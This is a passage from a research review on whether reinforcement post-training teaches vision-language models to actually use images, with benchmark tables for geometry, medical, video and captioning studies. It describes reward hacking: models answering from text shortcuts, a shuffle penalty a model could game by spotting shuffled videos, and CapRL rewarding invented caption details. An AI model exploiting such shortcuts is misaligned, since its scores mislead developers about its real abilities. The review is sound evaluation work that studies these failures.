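Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) reached similar results a few months earlier in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*. Their framework, Hallucination-as-Cue, removes information a model needs, so it has to hallucinate, or invent, what is missing. They trained the same two models on Geometry3K with blank images, with random images from other questions, or with the real images but most of the question text removed. The table gives average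 accuracy on four other mathematics benchmarks, with the share of the normal gain in brackets.

| Training input | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 39.7 | 50.9 |
| Correct images and text | 44.7 | 53.5 |
| Blank images | 42.3 (50%) | 53.2 (86%) |
| Random images | 42.5 (54%) | 54.2 (127%) |
| Question text removed | 42.3 (52%) | 53.5 (100%) |

The shares for blank images are close to those Ye and colleagues reported, despite different tests. The 7B model scored higher after training on the wrong images than on the right ones, but the difference is only 0.7 points and comes from two of the four benchmarks, so it could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some rewarded responses contain sound geometry alongside invented details, and that training reinforces the sound part.

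They also found that the trained models depended on images at test time. With blank test images, the normally trained 7B model fell from 53.5% to 30.7%, and the one trained on blank images fell from 53.2% to 31.5%. The normally trained model lost 22.8 points, slightly more than the 21.7 lost by the untrained model. This doesn't support their conclusion that current training leads models to rely more heavily on text.

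In *Thinking with Deltas*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose penalising answers that the image does not affect. They report that a 7B model trained with GRPO on ViRL lost almost no accuracy when they removed the test images. For a model trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, removing the images raised accuracy on MathVista, a mathematics benchmark with images, by 3.5 points. These results are hard to reconcile with the others. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the GRPO-trained 7B model lost 36.6 points on MathVista when the images were blank. Ye and colleagues measured a similar loss of 33 points for a 7B model they had trained mostly on ViRL.

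### Where the blind gains come from

Physics questions show the same pattern. For *SeePhys Pro*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prepared four versions of each of 1,000 physics problems. The first version is all text. The second moves the layout of the physical system into a diagram, the third moves the labels and quantities there too, and the fourth turns the whole problem into a single image. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B on about 8,000 other problems, which GPT-5-mini had selected as requiring their images.

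On the text version, accuracy rose from 9.9% to 18.3% after normal training and to 20.9% after training with black images. On the all-image version, it rose from 6.4% to 10.8% and 13.0%, respectively. The gap between the two versions widened from 3.5 points to 7.5 after normal training and 7.9 after training with black images. Some widening is expected when scores double, and the all-image score fell only from 65% of the text score to about 60%. Still, the gap should have narrowed if the model had learned to read diagrams from the training images.

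Xiang and colleagues then deleted text from the questions during blind training. The peak gain on MathVerse, another mathematics benchmark, was 26.6 points with a quarter of the text deleted, but the gain was close to zero with all of it deleted, so the model must have learned from the text. Although a single problem may be impossible to solve without its diagram, a model can learn the formulas, typical answers and phrasing that thousands of such problems share. Answer options were one source of the gains in mathematics, since deleting them reduced what the model could learn blind.

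These results also help explain why Zhang and colleagues saw gains after removing most of the question text. Their models still had the diagrams, many of which show the given lengths and mark the unknown. Either the text or the image alone seems to provide enough information for some useful practice. When Xiang and colleagues removed both, the gains mostly disappeared.

Images did help in some of the physics tests. Qwen3-VL-4B did clearly better when trained with images than when trained blind on PhyX and OlympiadBench, two benchmarks that Xiang and colleagues had not built.

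### How much accuracy survives without the image

Before training on a set of questions, a developer can check how many of them a model already answers without looking. Dividing the score without images by the score with them is misleading for multiple-choice questions, because guessing raises both. Ye and colleagues subtract the expected score from guessing first:

retention = (accuracy without image − chance) ÷ (accuracy with image − chance)

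A retention of 0 means that the model does no better than chance without the image, and a retention of 1 means that the image makes no difference. Chance is 1/k for a question with k options, averaged over the test, and zero for open questions.

Correcting for chance matters a lot for BLINK, a test of visual perception. The untrained 3B model scored 49.3% on BLINK with images and 40.9% without, a simple ratio of 0.83. On the multiple-choice part of MathVerse it scored 46.5% and 39.4%, a ratio of 0.85. The ratios are similar, but chance is 37.7% on BLINK and only 26.0% on MathVerse. After the correction, retention is 0.27 on BLINK and 0.66 on MathVerse, so the model keeps about two thirds of its above-chance accuracy on MathVerse without the images.

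Retention becomes unstable when the score with images is close to chance, as on BLINK, where the 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.45. It also depends on choosing the right chance level. On HallusionBench, a set of yes/no questions, retention is 0.79 if chance is set to zero and −0.26 if it is set to 50%. The model tested also matters, since a model that reads diagrams poorly will appear not to need them.

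### Reading a value, finding a point

A benchmark score also hides which visual skill has improved. Ye and colleagues separate three, using plots of labelled points:

- Cued readout: an arrow marks the point, and the model only has to read its coordinate.
- Finding a named point: the question names the point, and the model has to locate it before reading the coordinate.
- Discovery: the question gives only a relation, such as "the point with the smallest y-coordinate", and the model has to work out which point that is.

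The tests of the first two skills use pairs of images. Both images in a pair come with the same question, but they differ in one visual fact that changes the right answer. The model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. A model that ignores the image and always gives its most likely answer will give the same answer twice and score zero.

Training the 3B model on Geometry3K improved cued readout by 14.3 points with real diagrams and by 13.8 with gray canvases. A gray canvas has nothing to read, so the model must have become better at using or stating what it could already read. Its score for finding a named point hardly changed, rising 1.8 points after training on real diagrams and falling 2.8 after training on gray canvases.

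Discovery scores rose slightly in 3B models trained on ViRL, by 4 to 10 percentage points, and the models trained without images finished within 4 percentage points of those trained with them. The 7B model learned somewhat more from its diagrams. After normal training on Geometry3K, it improved by 3.5 percentage points at finding a named point, while its gain after blind training was too small to distinguish from zero. But on plots with 20 points, its discovery score went from 47% to 46% after either kind of training.

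### Losing a skill while the score stays high

In a longer experiment, Ye and colleagues trained the 3B model, including its vision encoder, for 400 steps with real diagrams. The table gives percent accuracy in two independent runs.

| Step | Geometry questions, run 1 | Run 2 | Finding a named point, run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 45.5 | 45.5 |
| 100 | 43.1 | 42.8 | 47.7 | 46.5 |
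| 200 | 48.3 | 49.6 | 45.0 | 44.7 |
| 400 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 40.7 | 41.3 |

By the end of training, both models were far better at geometry questions than the untrained model, but their scores for locating a named point had fallen by 4 to 5 points. Ye and colleagues call this loss grounding corrosion. A developer who watched only the geometry score would have missed it, but keeping the version with the best geometry score would have avoided most of it. That score peaked at step 200, when the locating score was still within one point of its starting level.

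The cause is unclear because this experiment unfroze the encoder and also differed from the 100-step runs in training length, question set and reward. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) describes a related loss in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose perception performance fell by 7% in one case after training on reasoning rewards alone. The loss isn't inevitable, since MiMo-VL-7B-RL stayed close to its level before reinforcement learning.

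The models trained without images often made the same errors. The three 3B models trained on gray canvases each failed between 45 and 51 pairs that the untrained model had solved. Of the 59 pairs that at least one of them failed this way, all three failed 39. All three were wrong on 40 individual images, and they gave the same wrong answer on 39 of those. A common mistake was to answer 1 when the coordinate was −1. At least one of the models trained on real diagrams made the same mistake on 29 of the 39 images, so these errors probably come from tendencies that the model had before training and that training on geometry questions strengthened.

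### A question that requires looking

Ye and colleagues argue that training will teach a visual skill if the model needs the image to earn the reward and succeeds often enough to learn. They built a set of questions to meet both conditions.

One scene shows eight labelled points, and the question asks for the x-coordinate of the point with the smallest y-coordinate. That point is K8, at (−1, −1), so the answer is −1. In a second version of the scene, only K8 moves, to (6, −1). It is still the lowest point, but the answer is now 6. The question has the same wording in both versions, so a fixed guess can't be right for both.

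In other pairs, the change makes a different point the lowest, or alters the image without affecting the answer. The model therefore has to respond only to changes that affect the answer. A second type of question asks only for the point's label. The 720 scene programs each produced two images, which gave 2,880 training questions on plots with 8 or 12 points. Plots with 20 points appeared only in testing.

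To check the first condition, the researchers sampled 16 answers to every question from the untrained 7B model without the image, and only 0.3% were right. To check the second, they sampled 16 more per question with the image. For 92.9% of the questions, the image raised the success rate and the answers included both right and wrong ones, so GRPO could compare them.

In *Is Visual Prompting All You Need?* (2026), training Qwen3-VL-4B with plain images on spatial problems that were too hard for it lowered its accuracy from 1.4% to 0.8%. When the images included text symbols that highlighted the relevant structure, accuracy rose to 5.2%. Both runs started at 1.4%, so the initial success rate can't fully explain the difference. The symbols may have made it easier for the model to learn from its few successes.

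Training on K8-style questions used ordinary GRPO and kept the vision encoder frozen. Half of the reward was for correctness and half for format. The table gives the 7B model's accuracy on new 20-point plots.

| Skill | Untrained | Real images, 30 steps | Real images, 100 steps | Gray canvases, 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cued readout | 61.0 | 82.0 | 89.0 | 64.0 |
| Finding a named point | 62.0 | 90.0 | 95.0 | 68.0 |
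| Discovery | 42.5 | 74.0 | 87.5 | 38.5 |

Discovery accuracy rose from 42.5% to 87.5% on plots more crowded than any in training. A run with a different random seed reached 89.5%. The two other skills also improved, although the training questions never named or marked the point whose coordinate they asked for. The training reward was a poor measure of this progress because it passed 97% of its maximum by step 13, while discovery on the harder plots kept improving until about step 75.

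The model also learned to discover points from training questions that named the point and asked for its coordinate, as long as other questions asked which point satisfied a relation. Three runs trained this way scored about 4 points lower than the discovery-trained runs, a difference that could be due to chance. The model could apparently combine the two skills without practising them together.

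### Two uses of the gray canvas

The models' answers depended on the images in both tests. Replacing the test images with gray canvases reduced the trained model's discovery score to zero. That score slightly exaggerates the effect, because the model answered "0" every time and no point in these scenes has a coordinate of 0. On another set of scenes, with the images removed, the models were right about 7% of the time, which is what guessing among the 14 possible coordinates would give.

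The second control trained models on gray canvases and tested them on real images. After 30 steps, discovery had fallen from 42.5% to 38.5%. Across four seeds, models trained on real images finished 35.4 points ahead of those trained on gray canvases, and the gap varied little between seeds. On Geometry3K, training on gray canvases had produced at least half of the gain from training on real images.

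The gray-canvas model may have had almost nothing to learn from, because it answered correctly in fewer than 1 in 1,000 training responses at the start and about 3 in 100 at step 30. The comparison shows that the images were necessary for the gain, but it can't separate the effect of seeing images from the effect of receiving rewards.

### A caption that gives the answer away

In another experiment, Ye and colleagues kept the real images and questions but added a caption to each prompt. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, wrote the captions without seeing the questions, but the captions still often listed enough coordinates to answer them. Given only the caption, the untrained 7B model answered 58% of discovery questions about 8-point plots and 44.5% about 12-point plots.

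The models trained with captions answered 97% to 99% of questions correctly by step 30 and earned as much reward as those trained without captions. But when they answered from the image alone, their discovery score on 20-point plots had risen by only 12.0 percentage points, compared with 32.3 for the same seeds trained without captions. With captions supplied during the test, they scored between 61.0% and 65.5%, still below the 73.0% to 76.0% that the models trained without captions reached from images alone.

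Developers could easily leak answers this way by accident, for example by attaching a description or extracted text to an image to help the model. The image is still in the prompt and the answer key is still correct, but the model gets less practice at reading the image.

### What changes inside the model

The vision encoder stayed frozen, so the trained 7B model received the same numbers from each image as the untrained one. The improvement had to come from how the language model used them.

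Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, looked for this kind of change in a 3B model trained on four game-like tasks, such as crossing a frozen lake without falling into holes. Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on separate questions about the scenes by up to about 11 points, whereas training it to imitate expert play did not raise accuracy. The researchers also trained small classifiers to predict the right answers from the model's internal activity. On the frozen lake task, a classifier using the vision encoder's output stayed between 66% and 69% accurate throughout the model's training, while one using a middle layer of the language model rose from 81% to 92%.

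The language model also paid slightly more attention to the image. When the researchers artificially increased that attention in the untrained model, they recovered part of the gain. But training raised the attention on the average image token only from 34% to 36% of what a typical token receives, so attention is probably only part of the explanation.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, found a similar pattern in three families of publicly released models. Reinforcement learning mainly refined the middle and late layers of the language model, and freezing either group of layers during training removed most of the gains. They measured vision by counting the questions a model answered correctly with the image but incorrectly with a black image in its place. The average benchmark score rose steadily from the original model through imitation to reinforcement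 learning, but the vision measure did not.

### How far the new skill carries

Ye and colleagues built their paired tests of finding named points before they created the new training questions. The 7B model's score on these tests rose from 76.8% to 94.8% after 100 training steps. After 30 steps, it had gained 16.2 points when trained with the real images and 0.2 points when trained with gray canvases, so this improvement also came from the images.

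The skill did not carry over equally to other kinds of picture. Accuracy at reading marked values in another style of plot started at 67.3% and rose by at most 5.3 percentage points. The untrained model already read 99.3% of the table pairs correctly, so training could barely improve that score.

Training only on the constructed questions also damaged other abilities. Ye and colleagues mixed them with ordinary questions from ViRL in different proportions, keeping total training the same. The table shows percent accuracy after 30 steps, with one run per mixture.

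| Share of constructed questions | Discovery, 20-point plots | New ViRL questions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 47.0 | 50.9 |
| None | 46.0 | 54.8 |
| One third | 74.5 | 51.9 |
| Two thirds | 74.0 | 52.2 |
| All | 80.0 | 41.9 |

Training on constructed questions alone lowered the model's accuracy on ViRL by 9 points. Nearly all of the loss was on multiple-choice questions, where accuracy fell from 64.0% to 32.5%. The model also lost 15 points on MathVista and 8 on BLINK, even though BLINK tests perception. It scored slightly below chance on BLINK without images, so it may have partly lost the ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

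Training on a mixture in which one third of the questions were constructed avoided these losses and kept more than 80% of the gain in discovery. The resulting model scored about 3 points lower on ViRL than one trained on ordinary questions alone. That looks like a good tradeoff for a developer who wants a model that can both solve problems and find things in images.

It is unclear whether this would work on photographs. A program drew all the scenes, so it could change one fact at a time and calculate the right answer, which is much harder with a real street or kitchen. The trained models were also small (3 and 7 billion parameters) and came from a single family.

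The choice of task matters even among synthetic images. Ye and colleagues trained four versions of a model on another constructed set of 3,000 image pairs with three question templates. All four improved at cued readout, by 15 to 23 points, but none got better at finding a named point.

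## Medical and video questions: does the answer depend on what is shown?

Blind training on geometry tests whether a model needed images to improve. A simpler test is to give a trained model the wrong image. If its answers stay the same, they probably did not depend on the correct image.

Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran this test on medical questions with three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B: the original model, one trained with RLVR on medical exam questions without images, and one trained with RLVR on PMC-VQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about figures from medical papers. They used 100 questions from each of four benchmarks: PMC-VQA, PathVQA (microscope slides of tissue), and SLAKE and VQA-RAD (mostly radiology). Each model answered every question with the right image, with a plain gray image, and with a random image from the same benchmark.

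The comparison gives three measures:

- Visual reliance is accuracy with the right image minus accuracy with the swapped image.
- Blank drop is accuracy with the right image minus accuracy with the gray image.
- Image sensitivity is the share of answers that differ between the right and the swapped image, whether or not either answer is correct.

| Model | Accuracy | Visual reliance | Blank drop | Image sensitivity |
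|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5% | 12.7 points | 13.0 points | 48.2% |
| Trained on text only | 56.2% | 10.5 points | 11.5 points | 50.0% |
| Trained with images | 58.8% | 10.0 points | 12.5 points | 39.8% |

Training with images raised accuracy by 2.3 points and lowered image sensitivity by 8.4. Zafar and colleagues conclude that the model became more accurate while using images less, and that 60% of its answers ignore the image. The 60% claim is too strong, because an answer that stays the same when the image is swapped can be right for both images. For example, "Is the liver normal?" has the same answer for any two scans of healthy livers. On yes/no questions where half of the images call for a "yes", a model that read every image correctly would change its answer after only about half of the random swaps.

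About half of the fall in sensitivity came from fewer switches between wrong answers, which is hardly a loss. After the swap, the original model changed 26.8% of its answers from right to wrong, 14.0% from wrong to right, and 7.4% from one wrong answer to another. For the model trained with images, the shares were 23.2%, 13.3% and 3.3%.

The paper gives no confidence interval for the fall in sensitivity. With 400 questions, the standard error of a difference like this is about 3.5 points if we treat the two sets of answers as independent. So the fall is probably real, but the rise in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

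### Which benchmarks give the answer away

The results for two benchmarks, in percent, show different effects of training.

| Benchmark | Model | Right image | Gray image | Swapped image | Image sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMC-VQA | Original | 50 | 29 | 25 | 63 |
| PMC-VQA | Trained on text only | 44 | 30 | 25 | 65 |
| PMC-VQA | Trained with images | 57 | 48 | 44 | 55 |
| VQA-RAD | Original | 54 | 44 | 45 | 43 |
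| VQA-RAD | Trained on text only | 63 | 51 | 49 | 42 |
| VQA-RAD | Trained with images | 63 | 44 | 46 | 29 |

The PMC-VQA results are the strongest evidence for a shortcut. Each question has four options, so the original model's 25% accuracy with swapped images matches chance. Training with images raised accuracy by 7 points when the model was tested with the right image, but by 19 points when it was tested with a gray or swapped one. On Ye and colleagues' chance-corrected retention measure, the model kept 16% of its above-chance accuracy with gray images before training and 72% afterward. It had evidently learned to pick the right option from the wording of questions like those in its training set.

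The VQA-RAD result is harder to interpret because most of the dataset's closed questions have yes-or-no answers. Zafar and colleagues report that the text-only model kept 81% of its accuracy with gray images, but random guessing would have kept 79%. After correcting for chance, the model kept only 8% of its above-chance accuracy.

For the model trained with images, sensitivity on VQA-RAD fell from 43% to 29% while visual reliance rose from 9 points to 17. The paper attributes this to the model learning more reliable text shortcuts. But such shortcuts should also have raised its scores with gray and swapped images, and those scores barely changed. Its score rose nine points only with the right image, so the model may instead have become less erratic. With 100 questions, each of these scores has a standard error of about 5 points, so neither explanation is firmly supported.

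On PathVQA, no model showed statistically significant reliance on the image. The text-only model scored higher with the wrong slides (65%) than with the right ones (56%), but the 95% interval for its visual reliance runs from −21 to +5 points, which includes zero. For the model trained with images, the interval runs from −7 to +16, so that model may still rely substantially on the image. With gray images, the models scored 48% to 52%. PathVQA's closed questions are also yes/no, so these scores are close to chance and give no sign of clues in the text. Across the three benchmarks other than PMC-VQA, the models averaged 50% to 53% with swapped images. The evidence that training taught a text shortcut therefore comes mainly from PMC-VQA.

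### Descriptions that do not affect the answer

Zafar and colleagues also counted responses whose reasoning contained a visual claim, using a program that looked for words such as "visible", "upper" or "irregular" in statements that went beyond restating the question. Between 68% and 74% of responses contained one. In 38% of the original model's responses, and 43% of those from the model trained with images, the reasoning contained a visual claim but the answer stayed the same after the swap.

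*When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, a summary from the same group, Cohere Labs Community, describes these figures as shares of the visual claims, but they are shares of all responses. The original model's answer stayed the same in 54.5% of responses with a visual claim and 51.8% of all responses. For the image-trained model, the rates were 60.9% and 60.2%. Knowing whether a response describes the image therefore gives almost no information about whether its answer depends on the image.

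The program checked only the wording of the descriptions, so its results don't show whether they were false. One printed example clearly is, though. Given a chest X-ray and asked whether the liver was normal, the text-only model noted that such images don't show the liver in detail, then described a liver of normal size and shape. The model trained with images declined to confirm that the liver was normal.

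### Where the text-only result came from

The trained models came from an earlier project, *MedVLThinker*, in which Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL models with GRPO on either 16,512 text-only exam questions or 115,456 questions from PMC-VQA. They had first removed questions that a 3B model answered correctly in none of 16 attempts or in at least seven. Over six medical benchmarks with images, the 7B model's average rose from 53.5% to 54.9% after text-only training, but only to 53.7% after training with images. The 3B model also scored higher after text-only training (53.2%) than after training with images (52.3%).

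This result led Zafar and colleagues to suspect that the benchmarks could be solved without looking at the images. Judging by the individual scores, a simpler explanation for the 7B model is that exam questions may have taught it medical reasoning that helped most on the exam-like tests. Its largest gains from text-only training were 5.5 points on MedXpertQA-MM, which demands complex reasoning, and 3.9 on the health questions in MMMU. Its average on the four benchmarks in the swap test fell from 62.3% to 62.0%.

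Training with images lowered the average on those four benchmarks to 60.6%, whereas the 400-question sample showed a gain. Only PMC-VQA clearly improved, from 49.3% to 55.4%. The original model scored 68.8% on VQA-RAD in Huang and colleagues' tests but 54% in the swap test, a gap too large to be explained by the random choice of 100 questions. Differences in prompting, answer extraction or question selection could explain the gap, and could also have produced the nine-point gains on VQA-RAD. The evidence that training raised accuracy while weakening the use of images is therefore strongest for PMC-VQA.

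Comparing the two training sets doesn't isolate what images contribute either, because the sets differ in subject matter and size, and the models went through the text questions five times but the image questions only once. Huang and colleagues suspect that the quality of PMC-VQA is the problem, since GPT-3.5 wrote its questions from figure captions. Blind training on geometry avoided the differences between sets by keeping the questions the same.

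### A reward for changing the answer

If a correctness reward does not make a model use the image, an obvious remedy is to reward it for giving a different answer to a different image. Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, tried this four months later with the reward

reward = (1 if the answer is correct) + 0.5 × (1 if the answer changes on a look-alike image)

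On the same 400 questions, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 63.3%, with a 95% interval for the gain of 0.75 to 12.5 points. Neither of the *MedVLThinker* models had improved significantly. But the new model kept 69.8% of its answers when the images were shuffled, compared with 51.8% for the original, even though it had been rewarded for changing its answers. The paper reports this result as unfavourable to its method.

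The way the look-alikes were chosen may be part of the reason. For each training question, a program picked the most similar image with a different stored answer, but that answer was to another question. If the training question was "Is the liver normal?" and its answer was "yes", the program could pick an image stored with "no" for "Is there a fracture?" That image could also show a normal liver, and then the model should not change its answer. Some pairs had a similarity of 1.00 after rounding, so they may have been copies of the same image.

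It is also unclear how much the added reward contributed to accuracy. The training questions came from three of the four collections used for testing, and no model in the comparison was trained on the same questions for correctness alone.

The two papers also describe the shuffled-image test differently, though they report the same accuracies for it. The first describes swapping in another question's image, while the follow-up describes cutting the original image into patches and rearranging them. Rearranged patches keep an image's colours and textures, which might be enough to answer some questions about tissue. An unchanged answer would then be weaker evidence that the model had ignored the image.

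### A sudden change in video training

Shuffling a video's frames removes their order but keeps the content of each one. *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (Xu, 2026) used shuffling to test Qwen3-VL-8B throughout its training on video questions. The training used a GRPO-style method, with 90% of the reward for correctness and 10% for format. At each checkpoint, the model answered 640 five-option questions about the order or progression of events, once with the frames in order and once with them shuffled. These test questions came from a different source than the training questions.

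At first, about 75% to 78% of answers stayed the same after shuffling. Between training steps 16 and 24, the share jumped to about 91%, where it levelled off. A second run with a different random seed jumped at the same steps to nearly the same level. Xu interprets this as the sudden formation of a visual shortcut.

To counter it, Xu subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever an answer was correct but did not change after shuffling:

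reward = 0.9 × (correct) + 0.1 × (format) − λ × (correct and unchanged)

Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if not, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table gives the results, in percent, on the test questions after each run levelled off. The last two columns are differences between the other columns.

| λ | Unchanged answers | Accuracy | Correct and unchanged | Correct and changed | Wrong and changed |
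|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91 | 82 | 78 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 67 | 61 | 47 | 14 | 19 |
| 2 | 48 | 55 | 38 | 17 | 35 |

A stronger penalty made more answers depend on frame order, but most of the additional ones were wrong. At the highest strength, the share of answers that changed with frame order rose by 43 points, 13 from correct answers and 30 from wrong ones. Xu argues that the penalty removed inflated accuracy and left a core of answers grounded in the video. But by the study's measure, answers that did not depend on frame order still accounted for 38 of the remaining 55 points of accuracy.

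The reward formula helps explain the loss of accuracy. At a penalty strength of 1, a correct answer in the right format earns 0 if it stays the same when the frames are shuffled, while a wrong one earns 0.1. At a strength of 2, that correct answer earns −1. A model that is confident of the same answer whatever the order of the frames therefore earns more by giving a wrong one. A model that becomes less certain will change its answers more often, and lose accuracy, without making more use of the video. It could also learn to recognise a shuffled video and change its answer just to avoid the penalty.

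### Did the model stop watching?

With no penalty, the model answered 78% of questions correctly with the frames in order and gave the same answer when they were shuffled. Its accuracy on the shuffled videos was therefore at least 78%, compared with 82% on the normal ones. Nearly all of the questions it could answer were apparently answerable without the order of events, even if their wording suggests otherwise.

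So the model may have answered either from clues in the text and options or from details in individual frames. Shuffling the frames cannot distinguish these two cases, but a run with blank frames would. So would a test set in which the order of the frames decides the answer, such as one where the model must put shuffled clips back in sequence. The jump at steps 16 to 24 could also reflect better use of single frames, and comparing accuracy just before and after the jump would help check this.

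The evidence on timing is also mixed. Xu took checkpoints of the unpenalised model from before, during and after the jump and trained each for 50 more steps with a penalty of strength 1. The share of unchanged answers fell to 60% when the penalty started before the jump, but only to about 74–78% when it started during the jump. When the penalty started afterwards, the share stayed between 78% and 88%. Xu concludes that there is a critical window for early intervention.

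But the later checkpoints also started from a higher level. The main run used the same strength and applied the penalty from the first step, yet over its 150 training steps the share still climbed to 89% before falling to 67%. An early penalty therefore did not prevent the shortcut in that run, and the shortcut could later be reversed. GRPO might also explain some of the delay, since the penalty has no effect in groups where every response is correct and unchanged. Each timing and penalty strength had only one run, on one model.

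### Finer measures of dependence

An answer can depend on an image even if it stays the same when the image changes, so several groups reward something more gradual or more specific than a changed answer.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition*, present Vision-SR1, which has the model describe the image before it reasons. The same model then answers the question from the description alone, and the description earns a reward of 1 if that answer is correct. This measures whether the description is sufficient to answer the question, but not whether it is necessary. If the options give the answer away, any description earns the reward. A description that just states the correct answer also earns it.

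*VES-RFT*, by Hou, Li and colleagues, rewards a model for becoming less uncertain when it receives the image. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 50% without the image and 90% with it. Its uncertainty, measured as entropy, falls by 0.53 bits, from 1 bit to 0.47. The model can receive this reward even if it answers "yes" both times. Because an image can also make a model confident in a wrong answer, a checker provides a second reward for correctness. The checker needs object labels, and the examples in *Supplementary Materials for "VES-RFT"* concern only which objects are present.

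Both methods treat the image as a whole, whereas *Evidence-RL* (2026) tests whether an answer depends on the part of the image that should support it. The training program replaces the model's internal representation of that region with an average of its surroundings and measures how much less likely the response becomes. It then does the same to other regions of equal size. Comparing the results gives a margin m between −1 and 1, which is positive if the relevant region matters more than the others. A correct answer receives a reward of 0.90 at m = 0.2, 0.50 at m = 0 and 0.10 at m = −0.2.

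This works much better for counting than for yes/no questions about whether an object is present. In 90% of response groups for counting questions, *Evidence-RL* could give different rewards to responses with the same answer, compared with only 5% of groups for presence questions. A correct "no" is hard for any method of this kind to handle because an absent object has no region to hide.

*RAVEC* (Yang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) also hides the relevant region, by pixelating it, but uses the comparison to correct individual tokens. A slowly updated copy of the model predicts each next token once with the region visible and once with it pixelated. The difference between the two predictions gives a suggested change, making some tokens more likely and others less. The method applies the change only if it agrees with the reward for that response and with the rewards for other questions. Yang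 and colleagues add this filter because pixelation may change the model's predictions in ways that do not help it answer.

| Method | Tests | Compared with | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-SR1 | Average of eight benchmarks | Same training without the description reward | 1.4 (3B), 1.1 (7B) |
| VES-RFT | POPE, yes/no questions about objects | Models before this training | 4.9 (LLaVA-1.5-7B), 4.1 (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) |
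| *Evidence-RL* | Average of nine benchmarks | Model before this training | 5.9 (7B) |
| RAVEC | Average of ten benchmarks | Plain GRPO | 2.7 (3B), 1.4 (7B) |

The larger gains include whatever ordinary reinforcement learning would have added, so they don't show that VES-RFT and *Evidence-RL* work better than the other two. The gains over ordinary reinforcement learning are between 1 and 3 points.

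A higher score also doesn't prove that the model depends more on the image. Li and colleagues measured how often a model answered correctly even though Gemini-2.5-flash judged its description insufficient. For the 7B model, the reported average fell from 7.9% to 6.7% with the description reward. Nearly all of that drop came from MathVerse, where the rate fell from 15.5% to 4.7%. The rate rose on four of the other seven benchmarks. For the 3B model, the printed average without the reward is 7.6%, but the individual figures average about 5.7%, which would mean no improvement.

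Yang and colleagues tested this more directly by hiding a region of each image that had been chosen for a different image. If the gain came from directing the model to the right evidence, most of it should have disappeared. On the seven benchmarks reported in both sets of results, the 3B model gained 2.6 points over plain GRPO with the right regions and 1.9 points with the wrong ones. Roughly three quarters of the improvement therefore did not depend on hiding the right part of the image.

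## Captions graded by multiple-choice questions

Vision-SR1 rewards a model's description of an image if the model can then answer a question from the description alone. The same test can train a model that only writes captions. A reader who has seen only the caption answers multiple-choice questions about the image, and a program marks the answers. This provides a way to grade captions automatically even though an image has no single correct caption to compare them with.

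*CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a reward for detailed captions of photographs, charts and documents. Developers need millions of such captions because vision-language models learn to connect images with language by training on pictures paired with text.

### From questions to a reward

For each training image, Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote several multiple-choice questions with answer keys. A question was kept only if a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, answered it correctly with the image and incorrectly without it. About 75,000 images still had questions after this filter.

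The filter removes many questions whose wording or options give the answer away, and some of the wrong answer keys common in model-written questions. But one wrong answer without the image is weak evidence that a question needs it. If the wording lets a model answer correctly half the time, a single attempt without the image fails to catch the question half the time. The filter also drops most questions too hard for the small 3B model. The captioner starts as that same model, so the reward mainly teaches it to write down details it can already recognize.

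During training, the captioner writes a group of captions for an image. A text-only model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, reads one caption and one question at a time and picks an option. The program draws N questions at random from the image's set, repeats included, and shuffles the options each time:

reward = correct answers ÷ N

The answer options are shuffled because the text-only model favours some positions, and a caption could otherwise earn credit just because the correct answer sat in one of them. Averaging over several questions makes the reward less noisy. If a caption leads to the right answer 75% of the time, the reward has a standard deviation of 0.43 with one question and 0.15 with eight. GRPO then compares the captions in the group as usual. There is no format bonus, since a caption doesn't need a boxed answer.

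### Two captions and four questions

Suppose a photograph shows a red bicycle leaning against a café window, which has a sign that reads "Open". Two people sit at a table outside, and a dog lies under the table. The captioner writes two captions:

- Caption A: A red bicycle leans against a café window. Two people sit at a table outside.
- Caption B: A red bicycle with a wicker basket leans against a café window with an "Open" sign. Two people in straw hats sit outside with a dog under their table, and a waiter brings them drinks.

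The photograph has no basket, hats or waiter. The table gives the average reward for each question, assuming four options and a uniformly random guess when the caption doesn't help.

| Question | Caption A | Caption B |
|---|---|---|
| What colour is the bicycle? | 1 | 1 |
| What does the sign say? | 0.25 | 1 |
| How many people are sitting outside? | 1 | 1 |
| Which animal is under the table? | 0.25 | 1 |
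| Average | 0.625 | 1 |

Everything in caption A is true, but training makes caption B more likely, including its three invented details. Deleting those details would leave the reward at 1, so training does not favor a version of B without them. Adding a true detail that no question covers, such as the time on a clock, would also leave the reward at 1.

The reward also encourages guessing. Suppose the captioner can't quite read the sign. If it leaves the sign out, the text-only model still guesses right a quarter of the time. If it states its best reading, the text-only model answers correctly whenever that reading is correct. Stating a detail therefore raises the average reward whenever the detail is more than 25% likely to be true.

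### What the reward achieved

To test the captions, Xing and colleagues had a text-only model answer questions from eleven benchmarks using the captions alone.

| Captioner | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, untrained | 39.9 |
| The same model, rewarded by UnifiedReward | 38.4 |
| The same model, rewarded by Qwen2.5-VL-3B as judge | 42.5 |
| The same model, trained with CapRL | 48.3 |
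| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, untrained | 48.3 |

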